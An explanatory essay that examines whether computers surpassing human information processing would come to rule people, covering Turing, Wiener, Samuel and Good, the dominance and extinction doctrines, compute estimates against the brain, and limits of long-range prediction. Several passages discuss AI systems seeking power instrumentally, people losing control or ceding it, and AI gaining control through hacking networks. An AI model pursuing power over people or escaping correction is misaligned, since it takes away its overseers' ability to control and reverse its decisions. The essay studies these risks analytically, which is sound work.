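# Whether computers that process more information than people would come to rule them

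## What the claim says and where it comes from

The claim is that computers may surpass people in processing information without coming to rule them. The dispute over it is almost as old as the electronic computer, and both sides usually accept the forecast about processing. Lloyd (2001), in *How Fast, How Small, and How Powerful?*, expected human artifacts soon to process more information than human beings physically can. He concluded only that people might no longer be "where the action is", though as the makers of the devices they were well placed to enjoy what followed. Other writers have concluded that such machines would take control. Whether that conclusion follows depends a good deal on how the terms are defined.

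Information processing means taking in, transforming and putting out data. Engineers measure it in bits or operations per second, and neither figure depends on what the data are about. Capability is how well a system performs tasks, whatever people use it for. A goal is an outcome that a system's behaviour reliably steers towards, whether or not the system feels anything. Power is the ability to bring about outcomes, even when others resist. Ruling people means having lasting power over their collective decisions, power that they cannot take back.

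A pocket calculator multiplies eight-digit numbers faster than any person, so in arithmetic it has both the processing and the capability, but it has no goal and rules no one. If someone takes out the battery in the middle of a sum, nothing in its behaviour works towards getting the sum finished. It overcomes nobody's resistance, and even a billion calculators would not govern anyone. A traffic-light controller has slightly more power over people, because it holds up drivers who would rather go on. But it does not rule them, because the city can reprogram or remove it.

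To get from processing to rule, an argument normally passes through four links:

1. Machines process more information than people do.
2. The extra processing makes them better than people at predicting events and at acting on the predictions.
3. They have goals that power over people would serve.
4. They can take that power, or people give it to them.

A system may pursue power as an instrumental goal, that is, because power helps it achieve another goal, just as people want money for what it buys. Its goals need not include a drive to dominate, meaning a wish for power over others for its own sake.

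Each link depends on the ones before it, so the probability that all four hold is a product of conditional probabilities (the bar reads "given"):

P(all four) = P(processing) × P(prediction | processing) × P(goals | both) × P(power | all three)

With invented values of 0.95, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3, the product is about 0.11, although three of the four links are at least as likely as not. Sceptics can fairly say that a series of plausible steps may lead to an implausible conclusion. But the product covers only the cases in which every link holds, and computers could come to rule without one of them. People might, for example, hand their decisions to machines that have no goals for which power matters, and later find that they cannot take the decisions back. The link about goals would have failed, but people would still have lost control. If the four links together are enough for computers to rule,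 the product is a lower bound on the probability that they will, and the true figure may be much higher.

### What "does not imply" denies

A logician will read "does not imply" as "does not entail." On that reading, the claim is proved by one conceivable machine that processes more information than people and does not rule them, such as a computer larger than all others together that sits in a locked vault and calculates the digits of pi. The claim is then easy to grant, but it settles little, because a harm can be worth preventing even if it is not certain. A lit match in a hay barn does not entail a fire, for example, but it is still worth putting out.

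A scientist is more likely to take the claim to mean that giving machines more processing power, all else being equal, does not greatly raise the chance that they end up ruling. The harmless computer in the vault is hardly evidence for this, just as one healthy smoker is hardly evidence that smoking is safe. The relevant evidence is whether more capable systems more often seek, keep or receive power.

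Someone deciding how much to worry will want a third thing, the overall probability of machine rule, which depends on more than the effect of extra processing. Extra processing might multiply the chance by ten and still leave it at one in a hundred thousand. Or the chance might be high for reasons that have little to do with processing, such as people's readiness to let even mediocre software make decisions. A claim that the probability is low also needs to state the period it covers. A constant chance of 1 per cent a year comes to 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40 per cent, over fifty years.

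### The dispute from 1951 to 1965

None of the writers who began the dispute rested their case on entailment. They wrote about what people should expect, and on what conditions.

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid much of the groundwork of computer science, discussed the possibility on *The '51 Society*, a BBC radio discussion programme from Manchester. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing (1951) suggested that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers, since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He inferred that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), but did not explain there what the machines would want control for or how they would get it.

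Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes another remark from 1951 in which Turing allowed that machines might outthink people without ruling them. People might hold the machines "in a subservient position", perhaps by cutting their electricity at well-chosen times, but would still feel "greatly humbled" as a species. Turing assumed that people would recognise the right times to do so.

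Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), set out in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) to refute the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people put into it, and so must always remain open to human correction. His main example was a checkers-playing machine that IBM had developed. It chose moves by weighting factors such as pieces gained and mobility. Between games, it searched the record for the weights that best separated won games from lost ones. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat the person who had programmed it.

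Losing at checkers harms nobody, and the weight of Wiener's case rests on timing. He granted that people can probably understand any machine sooner or later. But understanding that arrives after the machine has finished its task comes too late to correct anything. One can write the condition for control as an inequality:

time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time until the harm is irreversible

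Faster machines leave people less time to intervene, and more complicated ones take longer to understand. In Wiener's examples, people act too late for different reasons. A driver sees the wall but doesn't brake in time. The owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity has months to act, but goes bankrupt because he learns about the unsold bottles half a year after he should have stopped. Wiener compared this to locomotor ataxia, in which patients have sound muscles but cannot stand because they don't sense the position of their limbs. An off-switch helps only if people know when to press it. Wiener also pointed out that the machine doesn't have to be more intelligent than its users for this to happen, because speed and precision are enough on many tasks.

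The timing argument explains how people can lose control of a process, but not how machines could come to rule them. For that, Wiener compared machines to slaves. A slaveholder wants a slave who is both intelligent and obedient, but Wiener argued that the two do not go together, and that a clever Greek philosopher owned by a less intelligent Roman must often have dominated his master. He wrote that as machines improve, the dominance Butler foresaw comes nearer. This comparison is probably the weakest part of the article, because the Greek had wishes of his own, and whether a machine has any is the point in dispute.

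Arthur Samuel, the IBM researcher who had taught a computer to play checkers, replied in the same journal, *Science*, that September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the core of his answer. Samuel wrote that a machine "does not possess a will" and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of it that has not been put in. He argued that any intentions it seems to show are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones derived from those by rules the programmer specified.

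This is a strong answer to the Greek slave example but a much weaker one to the bottle factory. The factory has no will either, and every intention at work there derives from the owner's, yet the owner is ruined. Rules that somebody wrote, applied to a goal that somebody had, can produce an outcome that nobody wanted. Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, recalled that Wiener himself had earlier attributed the danger to human "stupidities and shortcomings", not to any independent will of the machine. Samuel also called Wiener's later fears "largely unjustified". That was a reasonable verdict on the computers of 1981, but it has limited bearing on machines that did not yet exist. The objection about motive has held up better, and the computer scientist Yann LeCun and the psychologist Steven Pinker have since made versions of it.

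Burck (1964) reported a further argument of Samuel's in the *Fortune* article *Will the computer outwit man?*. Samuel's checkers program beat him through memory, accuracy and speed. In seconds, it did a detailed, unimaginative analysis that would take a man years. Samuel expected that machines would one day modify their own rules and design more powerful machines, but people would first have to show them how, which takes more understanding than the machine has. In Burck's paraphrase, man, as "the great originator", would necessarily be on top. Samuel admitted one apparent exception, a machine as complex as the brain that acted independently of people. He thought building one was about as likely as every American having a coronary on the same night.

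The argument assumes that people must understand intelligence in order to build it. Irving John Good, a British statistician, assumed nearly the opposite. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he expected the first such machine to contain a vast artificial neural network that would learn from positive and negative reinforcement, rather as a child does. Its makers might then not need a detailed knowledge of semantics, because the network would largely take care of it. Developers now train AI systems in broadly this way, and the systems have become very capable without their developers gaining a matching understanding of how they work. This supports Good's view on this point and removes much of the reassurance Samuel offered that the originator stays in control.

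Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Later writers mostly use the term "superintelligence" for a system that far outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

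Good did not think that more data alone would make a machine as capable as a person. He estimated that a person learns at most ten million statements in a lifetime, and that a computer of the early 1960s could already store that many without much difficulty. But the computer could not recall the right statement as well as a person could, so it was still far less capable, even though it had overtaken people on one measure of information.

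Good was more guarded than Turing about whether machines would rule people. He wrote that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make only if it were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Its value to the world would be immense, but "the sign is uncertain", meaning that it might prove a great loss; the human race might become redundant. Yet he opened the same article by stating that human survival depends on building the machine early. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, had already written that the outcome, utopia or extermination, would depend on how the machines handled the problem, and that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. He treated the machine's goals as something its builders have to decide, because intelligence would not decide them. Vinge, in *Technological Singularity*,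 quotes Good's forecast that an ultraintelligent machine was more probable than not within the twentieth century. The forecast was wrong, but that does not weaken his argument about docility.

### Rule by machines and rule by their owners

All four men wrote mainly about people on one side and machines on the other. But a machine can also help some people rule the rest. A government could subdue its rivals with a superintelligent system that it can correct or switch off whenever it likes. The motive would be human ambition, so the machine would not need any goal that power would help it achieve. Even if Samuel was right about the will of machines, most of humanity could still lose its say in how it is governed.

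In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) sort current expert opinion partly by whether people would stay in control of a superintelligent AI. In the dominance doctrine, the first actor to build superintelligence gains an overwhelming military and economic advantage over everyone else, and its operators keep the system under control. In the extinction doctrine, people lose control of the superintelligence, and humanity dies out or permanently loses its power. The two camps largely agree about how fast and how far AI will progress, but disagree about whether the operators can stay in control. Adherents of a third doctrine, replacement, expect AI to take over some or most human tasks without overturning the economic and geopolitical order, so they doubt that it will give anyone that sort of power.

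Rule by a machine and rule by its owners might look much the same to someone outside the winning group. The difference is whether the owners can still reverse the machine's decisions. People are ruling by means of the machine as long as its owners can do so; otherwise the machine rules, even if they legally own it.

That line can shift without a fight. Burck already distinguished the fear that computers would outwit people from the fear that people, charmed by computers' neat, clean decisions, would let them make the important ones. He thought the second fear would no longer matter if machines ever surpassed human brainpower, because their judgments would then be superior too. That doesn't follow, because a machine that is better at choosing means may still pursue the wrong end. The extinction doctrine, as Amadori and colleagues describe it, includes scenarios in which people gradually cede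 control as AI systems replace them in economic, political and social functions. Owners who ruled at the start of this process could come to be ruled themselves.

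## How much information people and computers process

The argument's first premise, that machines process more information than people do, is true, nearly true or false depending on what is counted. One can count the data that go in, the decisions that come out, or the operations in between, and for a person these numbers differ by many orders of magnitude. Machines overtook people decades ago by one measure and are still hundreds of times behind by another.

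### What a person takes in and puts out

A bit is the amount of information needed to choose between two equally likely answers. Picking one item out of about a million takes 20 bits, because 2^20 is about a million. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) used bits to compare tasks as different as typing, memorizing cards and playing the video game StarCraft, and found that people work at roughly 10 bits per second in most of them.

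Their typist copies a manuscript at 120 words a minute, or 2 words a second:

2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

English is so predictable that each new letter carries only about one bit of information, which is why the last factor is so low even though a keyboard has dozens of keys. Expert typists rely on this predictability and slow down sharply when they have to copy random letters.

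Slow fingers don't explain the typist's rate, because people can be about as slow when they only have to look. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a Rubik's Cube, then put on a blindfold and solve it from memory, which separates looking from moving. The cube has 4.3 × 10^19 possible arrangements, about 2^65, and one record-holder spent about 5.5 seconds looking. He took in 65 / 5.5, or about 12 bits per second, about the same as the typist's output. People do some other tasks faster, reading at 28 to 45 bits per second and recognising objects at 30 to 50. The figure of 10 bits per second is a rough estimate that could be off by a factor of five.

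A factor of five is small compared with the gap between what the senses take in and what a person acts on. A single cone cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, and an eye has some 6 million cones, so together they can transmit about 1.6 × 10^9 bits per second. The retina compresses this at least tenfold before it reaches the optic nerve, and only about one bit in a hundred million remains by the time a person acts.

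If each of the world's 8.2 billion people processes 10 bits per second, humanity processes 8.2 × 10^10 bits per second, which about 820 home internet connections of 100 megabits per second could carry. This comparison is not quite fair, because Zheng and Meister count only the differences in behaviour that matter to the task and ignore, for example, how hard the typist strikes the keys. An internet connection carries every bit of a film, including the film grain. It is fairer to compare the typist with a language model. By the same calculation, a model that writes 40 words a second produces 200 bits per second, twenty times as much as the typist, and a data centre can run many such conversations at once.

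Machines, then, produce output much faster than people. But the rate of output is a poor measure of the processing needed to produce it. In chess, a choice among 30 legal moves carries about 5 bits, whether a beginner makes it at once or a grandmaster thinks for ten minutes, so the grandmaster has by far the lower bit rate. To compare the processing itself, we would have to count operations, which nobody can do directly in a brain.

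### How many operations a brain is worth

Information processing is usually measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where one operation is a step of arithmetic such as an addition or multiplication. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform tasks as well as a brain does, given the right software. He consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods of estimating the answer.

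Carlsmith's "mechanistic method" estimates how much computing it would take to model the brain's working parts closely enough to reproduce what it can do. As a rough illustration, if 10^14 synapses (the connections between nerve cells) each pass on one impulse per second, and modeling each impulse takes ten operations, the total is 10^15 FLOP/s. Each of these factors could easily be several times higher or lower, and Carlsmith found estimates from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible.

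The functional method starts with a part of the brain whose job computers can already approximate, such as the retina, and scales up the computation required to the whole brain. Carlsmith trusts this method less because the retina may not be typical of the rest of the brain, and neuroscientists do not fully know what the visual cortex does.

The limit method looks for a ceiling in physics. According to a principle that the physicist Rolf Landauer put forward in 1961, erasing one bit of information takes at least this much energy:

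E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature, erasing a bit takes at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules, so a brain that runs on 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. If each operation in an equivalent computer stands for at least one bit that the brain erases, the computer should need no more than that many operations per second. Carlsmith does not consider the argument conclusive, but it is partly why he thinks there is an under 10 per cent chance that matching the brain takes more than 10^21 FLOP/s. His remaining method infers the brain's computing capacity from the communication between its parts. He mentions it mainly to encourage others to work on it.

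Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match a human brain. He stresses that it is easier to show that this much is enough than that it is necessary. A pocket calculator multiplies without imitating the nerve cells a person uses to multiply, so a well-designed program might match a brain with far fewer operations than a model of the brain would need. But Carlsmith also warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have been unusually sympathetic to low figures. A computer would need enough memory as well. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated a brain, he lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the strengths of its synapses, so he had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step.

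### How many operations the machines perform

Hilbert and López (2011), in *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information*, estimated that the world's general-purpose computers could carry out 6.4 × 10^18 instructions per second in 2007. They considered this comparable to the nerve impulses in one human brain, which they put at up to 10^17 per second, although it is 64 times that maximum. If an instruction counts as an operation, the computers equaled 6,400 brains at Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 operations per second per brain. On either count, they had far less capacity than the combined brains of the about 6.7 billion people alive at the time.

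Much of the computing capacity added in recent years consists of AI chips. The research organisation Epoch AI counts them in H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia chip that was most widely used in 2023 and 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Perhaps 12 to 16 million of these were running by then, because chips take time to install.

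An H100 performs roughly 10^15 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, so 20 million of them perform 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts other chips to H100 equivalents by their peak speed on 8-bit numbers. An H100 is about twice as fast on those, so the total would be 4 × 10^22. Both totals are theoretical peaks, and both leave out ordinary computers and phones. If five billion phones each performed 10^12 operations per second, they would add 5 × 10^21, only a quarter of the 16-bit total.

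By Hilbert and López's figures, general-purpose computing capacity grew by 58 per cent a year between 1986 and 2007. Eighteen more years at that rate would have brought the total to about 2.4 × 10^22, close to what the AI chips now reach. The match is partly luck, because the first figure counts instructions and the second counts floating-point operations. Still, the AI boom looks less like a break with the past when compared with that older trend.

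The total's current growth rate is less certain. Early in 2026, Epoch AI estimated that capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 2.7 to 4.1. That estimate includes 2023, when ChatGPT had just set off a rush for chips and growth was about sixfold. Epoch AI finds that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

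Both rates describe sales, and the total stock of chips follows with a slight delay. The stock tripled in 2025 to 20 million H100-equivalents, so about 13 million were sold that year. If sales grow 2.5 times in 2026, they add 33 million and bring the stock to 53 million, about 2.7 times its size a year earlier. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that compute capacity had grown 2.6 times in a year, so the lower rate seems to be the better guide for now.

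### When the totals would cross

At 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, one H100 is worth one person, and the machines draw level when there is an H100-equivalent for everybody alive. At the end of 2025 there was one for every 410 people. If capacity keeps growing by a constant factor, the time to close the gap is:

years = ln(gap) / ln(growth factor per year)

For a gap of 410 and growth of 3.3 times a year, this gives 6.02 / 1.19, or about five years. The table repeats the calculation for other values, counting from the end of 2025. The last row uses a level that Carlsmith thinks has less than a 10 per cent chance of being too low.

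| FLOP/s per brain | 8.2 billion brains | Gap | At 3.3 times a year | At 2.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 8.2 × 10^22 | 4.1 | 1.2 years (early 2027) | 1.5 years (mid-2027) |
| 10^15 | 8.2 × 10^24 | 410 | 5.0 years (early 2031) | 6.6 years (mid-2032) |
| 10^17 | 8.2 × 10^26 | 41,000 | 8.9 years (late 2034) | 11.6 years (mid-2037) |
| 10^21 | 8.2 × 10^30 | 410 million | 16.6 years (mid-2042) | 21.6 years (mid-2047) |

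Counting only chips that are already running delays each date by a few months. Even a hundredfold error in the estimate for the brain moves the date by only four or five years. The growth rate matters more. If it fell to 1.5 times a year, the crossing at 10^15 would be delayed until about the end of 2040.

There are good reasons to expect growth to slow, the most obvious being cost. In 2025 a B200, an Nvidia chip worth about 2.5 H100s, sold for about $37,000, or nearly $15,000 per H100-equivalent. Epoch AI notes that AI chips have become about 30 per cent more cost-effective each year. At that rate, the price per H100-equivalent would fall to about $2,600 by mid-2032. But with the stock growing 2.5 times a year, buyers would have to purchase 60 per cent of the mid-2032 stock in the final year alone. Those roughly 5 billion H100-equivalents would cost about $13 trillion, not including the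 buildings to house them. The world currently produces a little over $100 trillion worth of goods and services a year.

For the row at 10^17, the same calculation gives roughly $340 trillion, about three times what the world produces in a year. The dates in the lower half of the table could prove correct only if chips became cheaper much faster than they have so far, or if the world economy grew enormously, so they should not be taken as forecasts.

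Investment in AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026 and was already straining the buyers' finances. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June that the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter. An August analysis on the same page, which used Anthropic as its example, nevertheless concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Companies can borrow for a while, but not through several more years of growth like this unless the expected revenue comes in.

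Electricity is another constraint. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates that 15 million H100-equivalents draw over 10 gigawatts, before the overheads of servers and buildings. At that efficiency, 8.2 billion would need about 5,500 gigawatts, compared with about 160 for all human brains together. The world's power stations generate about 3,500 gigawatts on average. Newer chips do more computation per watt, so the real requirement would be lower, but efficiency would have to improve several times over to leave much electricity for other uses.

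A single company in Taiwan manufactures almost all of these chips, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. A war or a major earthquake there could also stop the growth within months.

The laws of physics would allow computers to be far more efficient and much faster than they are now. An H100 draws 700 watts and uses about 7 × 10^-13 joules for each 16-bit operation. That is more than 200 million times Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit at room temperature. Each operation erases many bits, so the true margin is smaller, but still large. Lloyd derived a far more distant limit in *Ultimate Physical Limits to Computation* (2000). A system with energy E can perform at most 2E/(πħ) operations per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. A computer that could use all the energy in one kilogram of matter would reach about 5 × 10^50. Nobody knows how to build one,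 but computers could overtake all 8.2 billion human brains at a far lower speed, since those brains together perform about 10^25 operations per second by Carlsmith's estimate.

### How the old forecasts fared

The roboticist Hans Moravec made a careful early estimate of the brain's computing power in *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998), using what Carlsmith later called the functional method. Moravec estimated that the retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take about 10^9 instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take about 10^14 instructions per second. He expected cheap machines to reach this speed in the 2020s.

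At 2025 prices, $1,000 buys about 7 × 10^13 FLOP/s of a B200's capacity, and the equivalent of $1,000 in 1998 money buys nearly twice that. Moravec's hardware has therefore arrived roughly on schedule, although this assumes that 16-bit arithmetic is enough and counts a fraction of a chip that is only sold whole. Carlsmith also cites Moravec's view that "computer power is the pacing factor for AI", which has held up less well. When Carlsmith wrote in 2020, a chip with 10^14 FLOP/s cost about $10,000, yet no program made it behave like a person. Much more capable programs followed, but only after companies had used far more computation to train them than it takes to run one.

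Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, made bolder predictions in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He estimated the brain's capacity at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. He predicted that a computer costing at most a few thousand dollars would match that by 2019, but the $10,000 chip of 2020 reached only 1/200 of it. He also expected machines to provide more than a tenth of all computing capacity, human brains included, by 2019. By his figure for the brain, that would have required about 1.7 × 10^25 calculations per second. In 2025, the AI chips still provided less than 1/800 of that.

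In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil lowered his estimate for the brain to 10^16 and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power around 2020. It bought about a thousandth as much. He had assumed that the computing power a dollar buys would keep doubling roughly every year, but for AI chips it has lately risen by about 30 per cent a year. He also predicted that the computers produced in a single year of the early 2030s would match all living human brains, which he put at 10^26 in total. If we extrapolate from today's chips, the whole stock would reach that total between 2033 and 2035, but the chips made in the last year alone would cost well over half of what the world now produces in a year. The totals have grown so fast because of rising spending, which can't outgrow the economy indefinitely.

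Whether Lloyd was right in 2001 that computers would "soon" process more information than people depends on what is counted. If one counts only what people do, at 10 bits per second each, computers were already ahead when he wrote. If one counts the operations in people's brains, at 10^15 per second each, AI chips had reached about a quarter of 1 per cent of the human total by the end of 2025. His prediction may still come true by the second measure, but it will have taken at least thirty years.

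Kurzweil was wrong about price and timing, but right about the direction of change in every case. Anyone who dismissed his forecasts altogether would have been more wrong than he was. But the forecasts could not show that a machine performing as many operations as a brain would be as capable as a person.

### Why equal operations do not mean equal ability

A program that sorts a billion records by comparing every record with every other needs about 5 × 10^17 comparisons. On the same computer, a program that sorts small groups and merges them needs about 3 × 10^10, less than a ten-millionth as many. A difference in software can therefore outweigh the 410-fold gap between machines and people many times over, in either direction. Nobody knows how efficient the brain's methods are, and they surely vary from one task to another.

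Much of the computation in machine learning happens during training, before the system performs its task. Carlsmith gives the example of an image classifier that takes about 10^19 operations to train and about 10^10 to label a picture. A machine can therefore be fast enough to run a program as capable as a person even if nobody has the computation, data or method to produce that program.

A chip that can multiply numbers faster than its memory delivers them is idle part of the time, and how often depends on the job. Epoch AI therefore treats its conversions into H100-equivalents as approximate, and as more accurate for training models than for running them. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* introduced an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. By that index, the capacity to run AI agents, which work through a task in many steps, had grown 4.6 times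 in a year, while raw 8-bit operations had grown 2.6 times.

Adding up brains is just as questionable, because the total of 8.2 × 10^24 FLOP/s is spread across 8.2 billion separate minds, most of them busy with the same things, such as seeing, walking and following a conversation. People can pool their conclusions only through speech and writing, at a few dozen bits per second by Zheng and Meister's figures, while chips in a data centre exchange billions of bits per second. The machine total is also divided. It includes the chips that choose which videos and advertisements people see, and Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped AI developers had the use of less than half of it at the end of 2025.

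If computers come to process more information than people in 2031 or 2032, that date would mark no particular change in what machines can do. Some abilities arrive long before it and others may arrive long after. In September 2026, according to Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record on mathematics benchmarks but trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on software engineering. Two months later, Epoch AI tested their successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, and four other models on real tasks from its staff's work, and none of the six met its standard for an employee. A lack of operations per second probably doesn't explain why they fell short, because by Carlsmith's estimate a single H100 already performs enough operations to match a person, and the companies behind the leading models each have more than a million H100-equivalents.

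## How far more computation improves prediction

Processing more information helps a computer gain power over people only to the extent that it improves the computer's predictions and plans. A machine that reads every newspaper in the world each morning gains no power from doing so unless it can then predict better than others what will happen, or what would happen if it acted. How well it can predict depends partly on the machine and partly on what it is predicting. Astronomers compute eclipses centuries ahead on modest computers, while no computer can forecast the weather on a particular afternoon three months from now.

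### The prediction horizon

In a chaotic system, two almost identical starting states soon develop in quite different ways. Suppose a forecaster measures the state of such a system with a small error δ0. As long as the error stays small, it grows by about the same factor in every equal stretch of time, so that after a time t it has become:

δ(t) = δ0 e^(λt)

The rate λ, which mathematicians call the Lyapunov exponent, says how fast errors grow in that system. Let Δ be the error at which the forecast is no better than a simple baseline, such as the average weather for the time of year. Setting δ(T) equal to Δ and solving for T gives the prediction horizon:

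T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ0)

Because of the logarithm, better measurements extend the horizon very slowly. If errors double every two days, λ is (ln 2)/2, or about 0.35 per day. A forecaster whose starting error is a hundredth of Δ can then predict about 13 days ahead. Instruments a thousand times as accurate add ln(1000)/0.35, or about 20 days, which makes the horizon 33 days, two and a half times as long as before. Another thousandfold improvement would add only 20 more days.

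Finer measurements also need more computation, because the computer has to simulate the finer detail. Halving the time step and the distance between grid points in all three dimensions takes 2^4 = 16 times as many operations. If that halves the starting error, 16 times as much computation extends the forecast by two days. AI computing capacity has recently grown about 2.5-fold a year, and at that rate a 16-fold increase takes three years.

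Real weather is probably harder to predict than the formula suggests. The American meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in *The Predictability of a Flow Which Possesses Many Scales of Motion* (1969) that the atmosphere may have a fixed limit, whereas the formula allows any horizon if the starting error is small enough. Errors grow much faster in small eddies than in large storms, and they spread from the small to the large, so each further refinement adds less time than the one before. If successive refinements added 8 days, then 4, then 2, then 1, and so on, the total would never exceed 16 days. In Lorenz's model, single clouds were predictable for about an hour, ordinary weather systems for a few days and the largest patterns for a few weeks. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) puts the limit for weather forecasts at about 15 days.

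Machine learning has improved forecasts mostly within that limit. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind reported that their model GenCast beat the leading European ensemble forecast on 97 per cent of the measures they compared, for forecasts up to 15 days ahead. The limit may be longer than meteorologists have thought. Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim (2025) adjusted the starting conditions of an earlier DeepMind model until its forecasts fitted the weather that followed, and the forecasts then stayed useful for more than 30 days. But making those adjustments required data on the later weather, which forecasters don't have in advance.

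### Engineers and chief executives

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), applied this reasoning about weather to companies and states. They accept that AI may come to process information far better than people, but argue that this skill helps less the further ahead one forecasts. At short range, a sophisticated forecaster easily beats a simple rule of thumb. Further out, everyone's error rises towards that of the rule of thumb, and extra skill adds almost nothing. They claim that small differences can have large effects in societies and that very many people, each hard to predict, act on one another, but not that societies are chaotic in the strict mathematical sense.

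Barak and Edelman therefore think an AI engineer would be worth much more than an AI chief executive. Other people can test a bridge design before anyone builds it, but a ten-year company strategy can be tested only over the ten years. Barak and Edelman imagine a contest between two firms, one with a human chief executive who has AI engineers and advisers, the other run entirely by AI. The AI chief executive would have a large advantage only if its strategies were too intricate to explain, like a queen sacrifice in chess that one can justify only by working through a vast number of possible replies. Outside chess, unforeseen events keep upsetting such calculations. Barak and Edelman also point to the fairly modest cognitive test scores of Swedish politicians and chief executives.

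One reader commented on the essay that scientists and engineers make long plans too. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture well before Grigori Perelman completed the proof, and many companies plan only for the next quarter. The objection is fair about the choice of jobs, but the argument concerns how predictable the subject is, and a mathematical conjecture does not change while someone works on it.

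Barak and Edelman's argument about training has held up less well. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions and learns from rewards. If the reward comes only after H steps and each step has a probability p of leading into a dead end, the chance of ever reaching the reward is (1 − p)^H. With p at 1 per cent, the chance is 37 per cent for 100 steps but only 0.004 per cent for 1,000. When they wrote, reinforcement learning had succeeded mainly in games. Developers have since used it to train language models that write software and carry out long series of actions on a computer, so delayed rewards were a smaller obstacle than they seemed, at least for work that a computer can check along the way.

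### Replanning and small advantages

A planner doesn't have to predict everything in advance. A ship's captain can cross an ocean without knowing the weather on the day of arrival. In the example where errors double every two days, someone who measures again every day never works with an error of more than about 1.4 (√2) times the measurement error, however long the plan runs. Barak and Edelman's argument is therefore strong against plans that must be fixed in advance but much weaker against plans that can change. Replanning helps a government more with decisions it can reverse, such as a yearly budget, than with those it can't, such as a declaration of war, and its opponents replan too.

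A planner can also win by foreseeing only slightly more than its rivals do. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, asked which tasks have "headroom", meaning room for machines to do much better than people. She saw little in noughts and crosses, which people already play perfectly, or in predicting chaotic systems such as the weather. But she thought contests often have plenty, because a contestant only has to be better than the opponent. A general who guesses the enemy's route correctly slightly more often than the enemy guesses his may win the war, even if both guess badly.

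Small advantages add up when there are many chances to use them. Someone who calls 52 per cent of even-odds events correctly will be ahead after a thousand equal bets about nine times in ten. Hindustan Times reports that one developer of an AI forecaster turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market where people bet on real events. Luck probably played a part, because this was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, and the best result among a great many traders would look impressive even if none of them had any skill. A seizure of power would also offer far fewer chances to use a small advantage than a betting market does.

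Another of Barak and Edelman's readers pointed out that an AI needs only one area in which its plans are far better than people's, so Barak and Edelman would have to rule out every such area. That is logically right, but machines have been far better than people at chess for decades without gaining power over anyone. The area would have to be one where winning brings control of something that matters, such as computer networks or weapons. Barak and Edelman count hacking among the skills of engineers, so an AI advantage in engineering is less reassuring, because an intruder can take over a network with little knowledge of what the world will look like in ten years.

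### AI against human forecasters

Forecasts of politics and economics directly test the diminishing-returns argument. A 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in Hindustan Times, compared ordinary forecasters with superforecasters, the people with the best records in such forecasting. Superforecasters could tell what would and would not happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead, so human skill alone extended the range fivefold. If more skill stops helping beyond some horizon, that horizon is well over two months away for many political questions.

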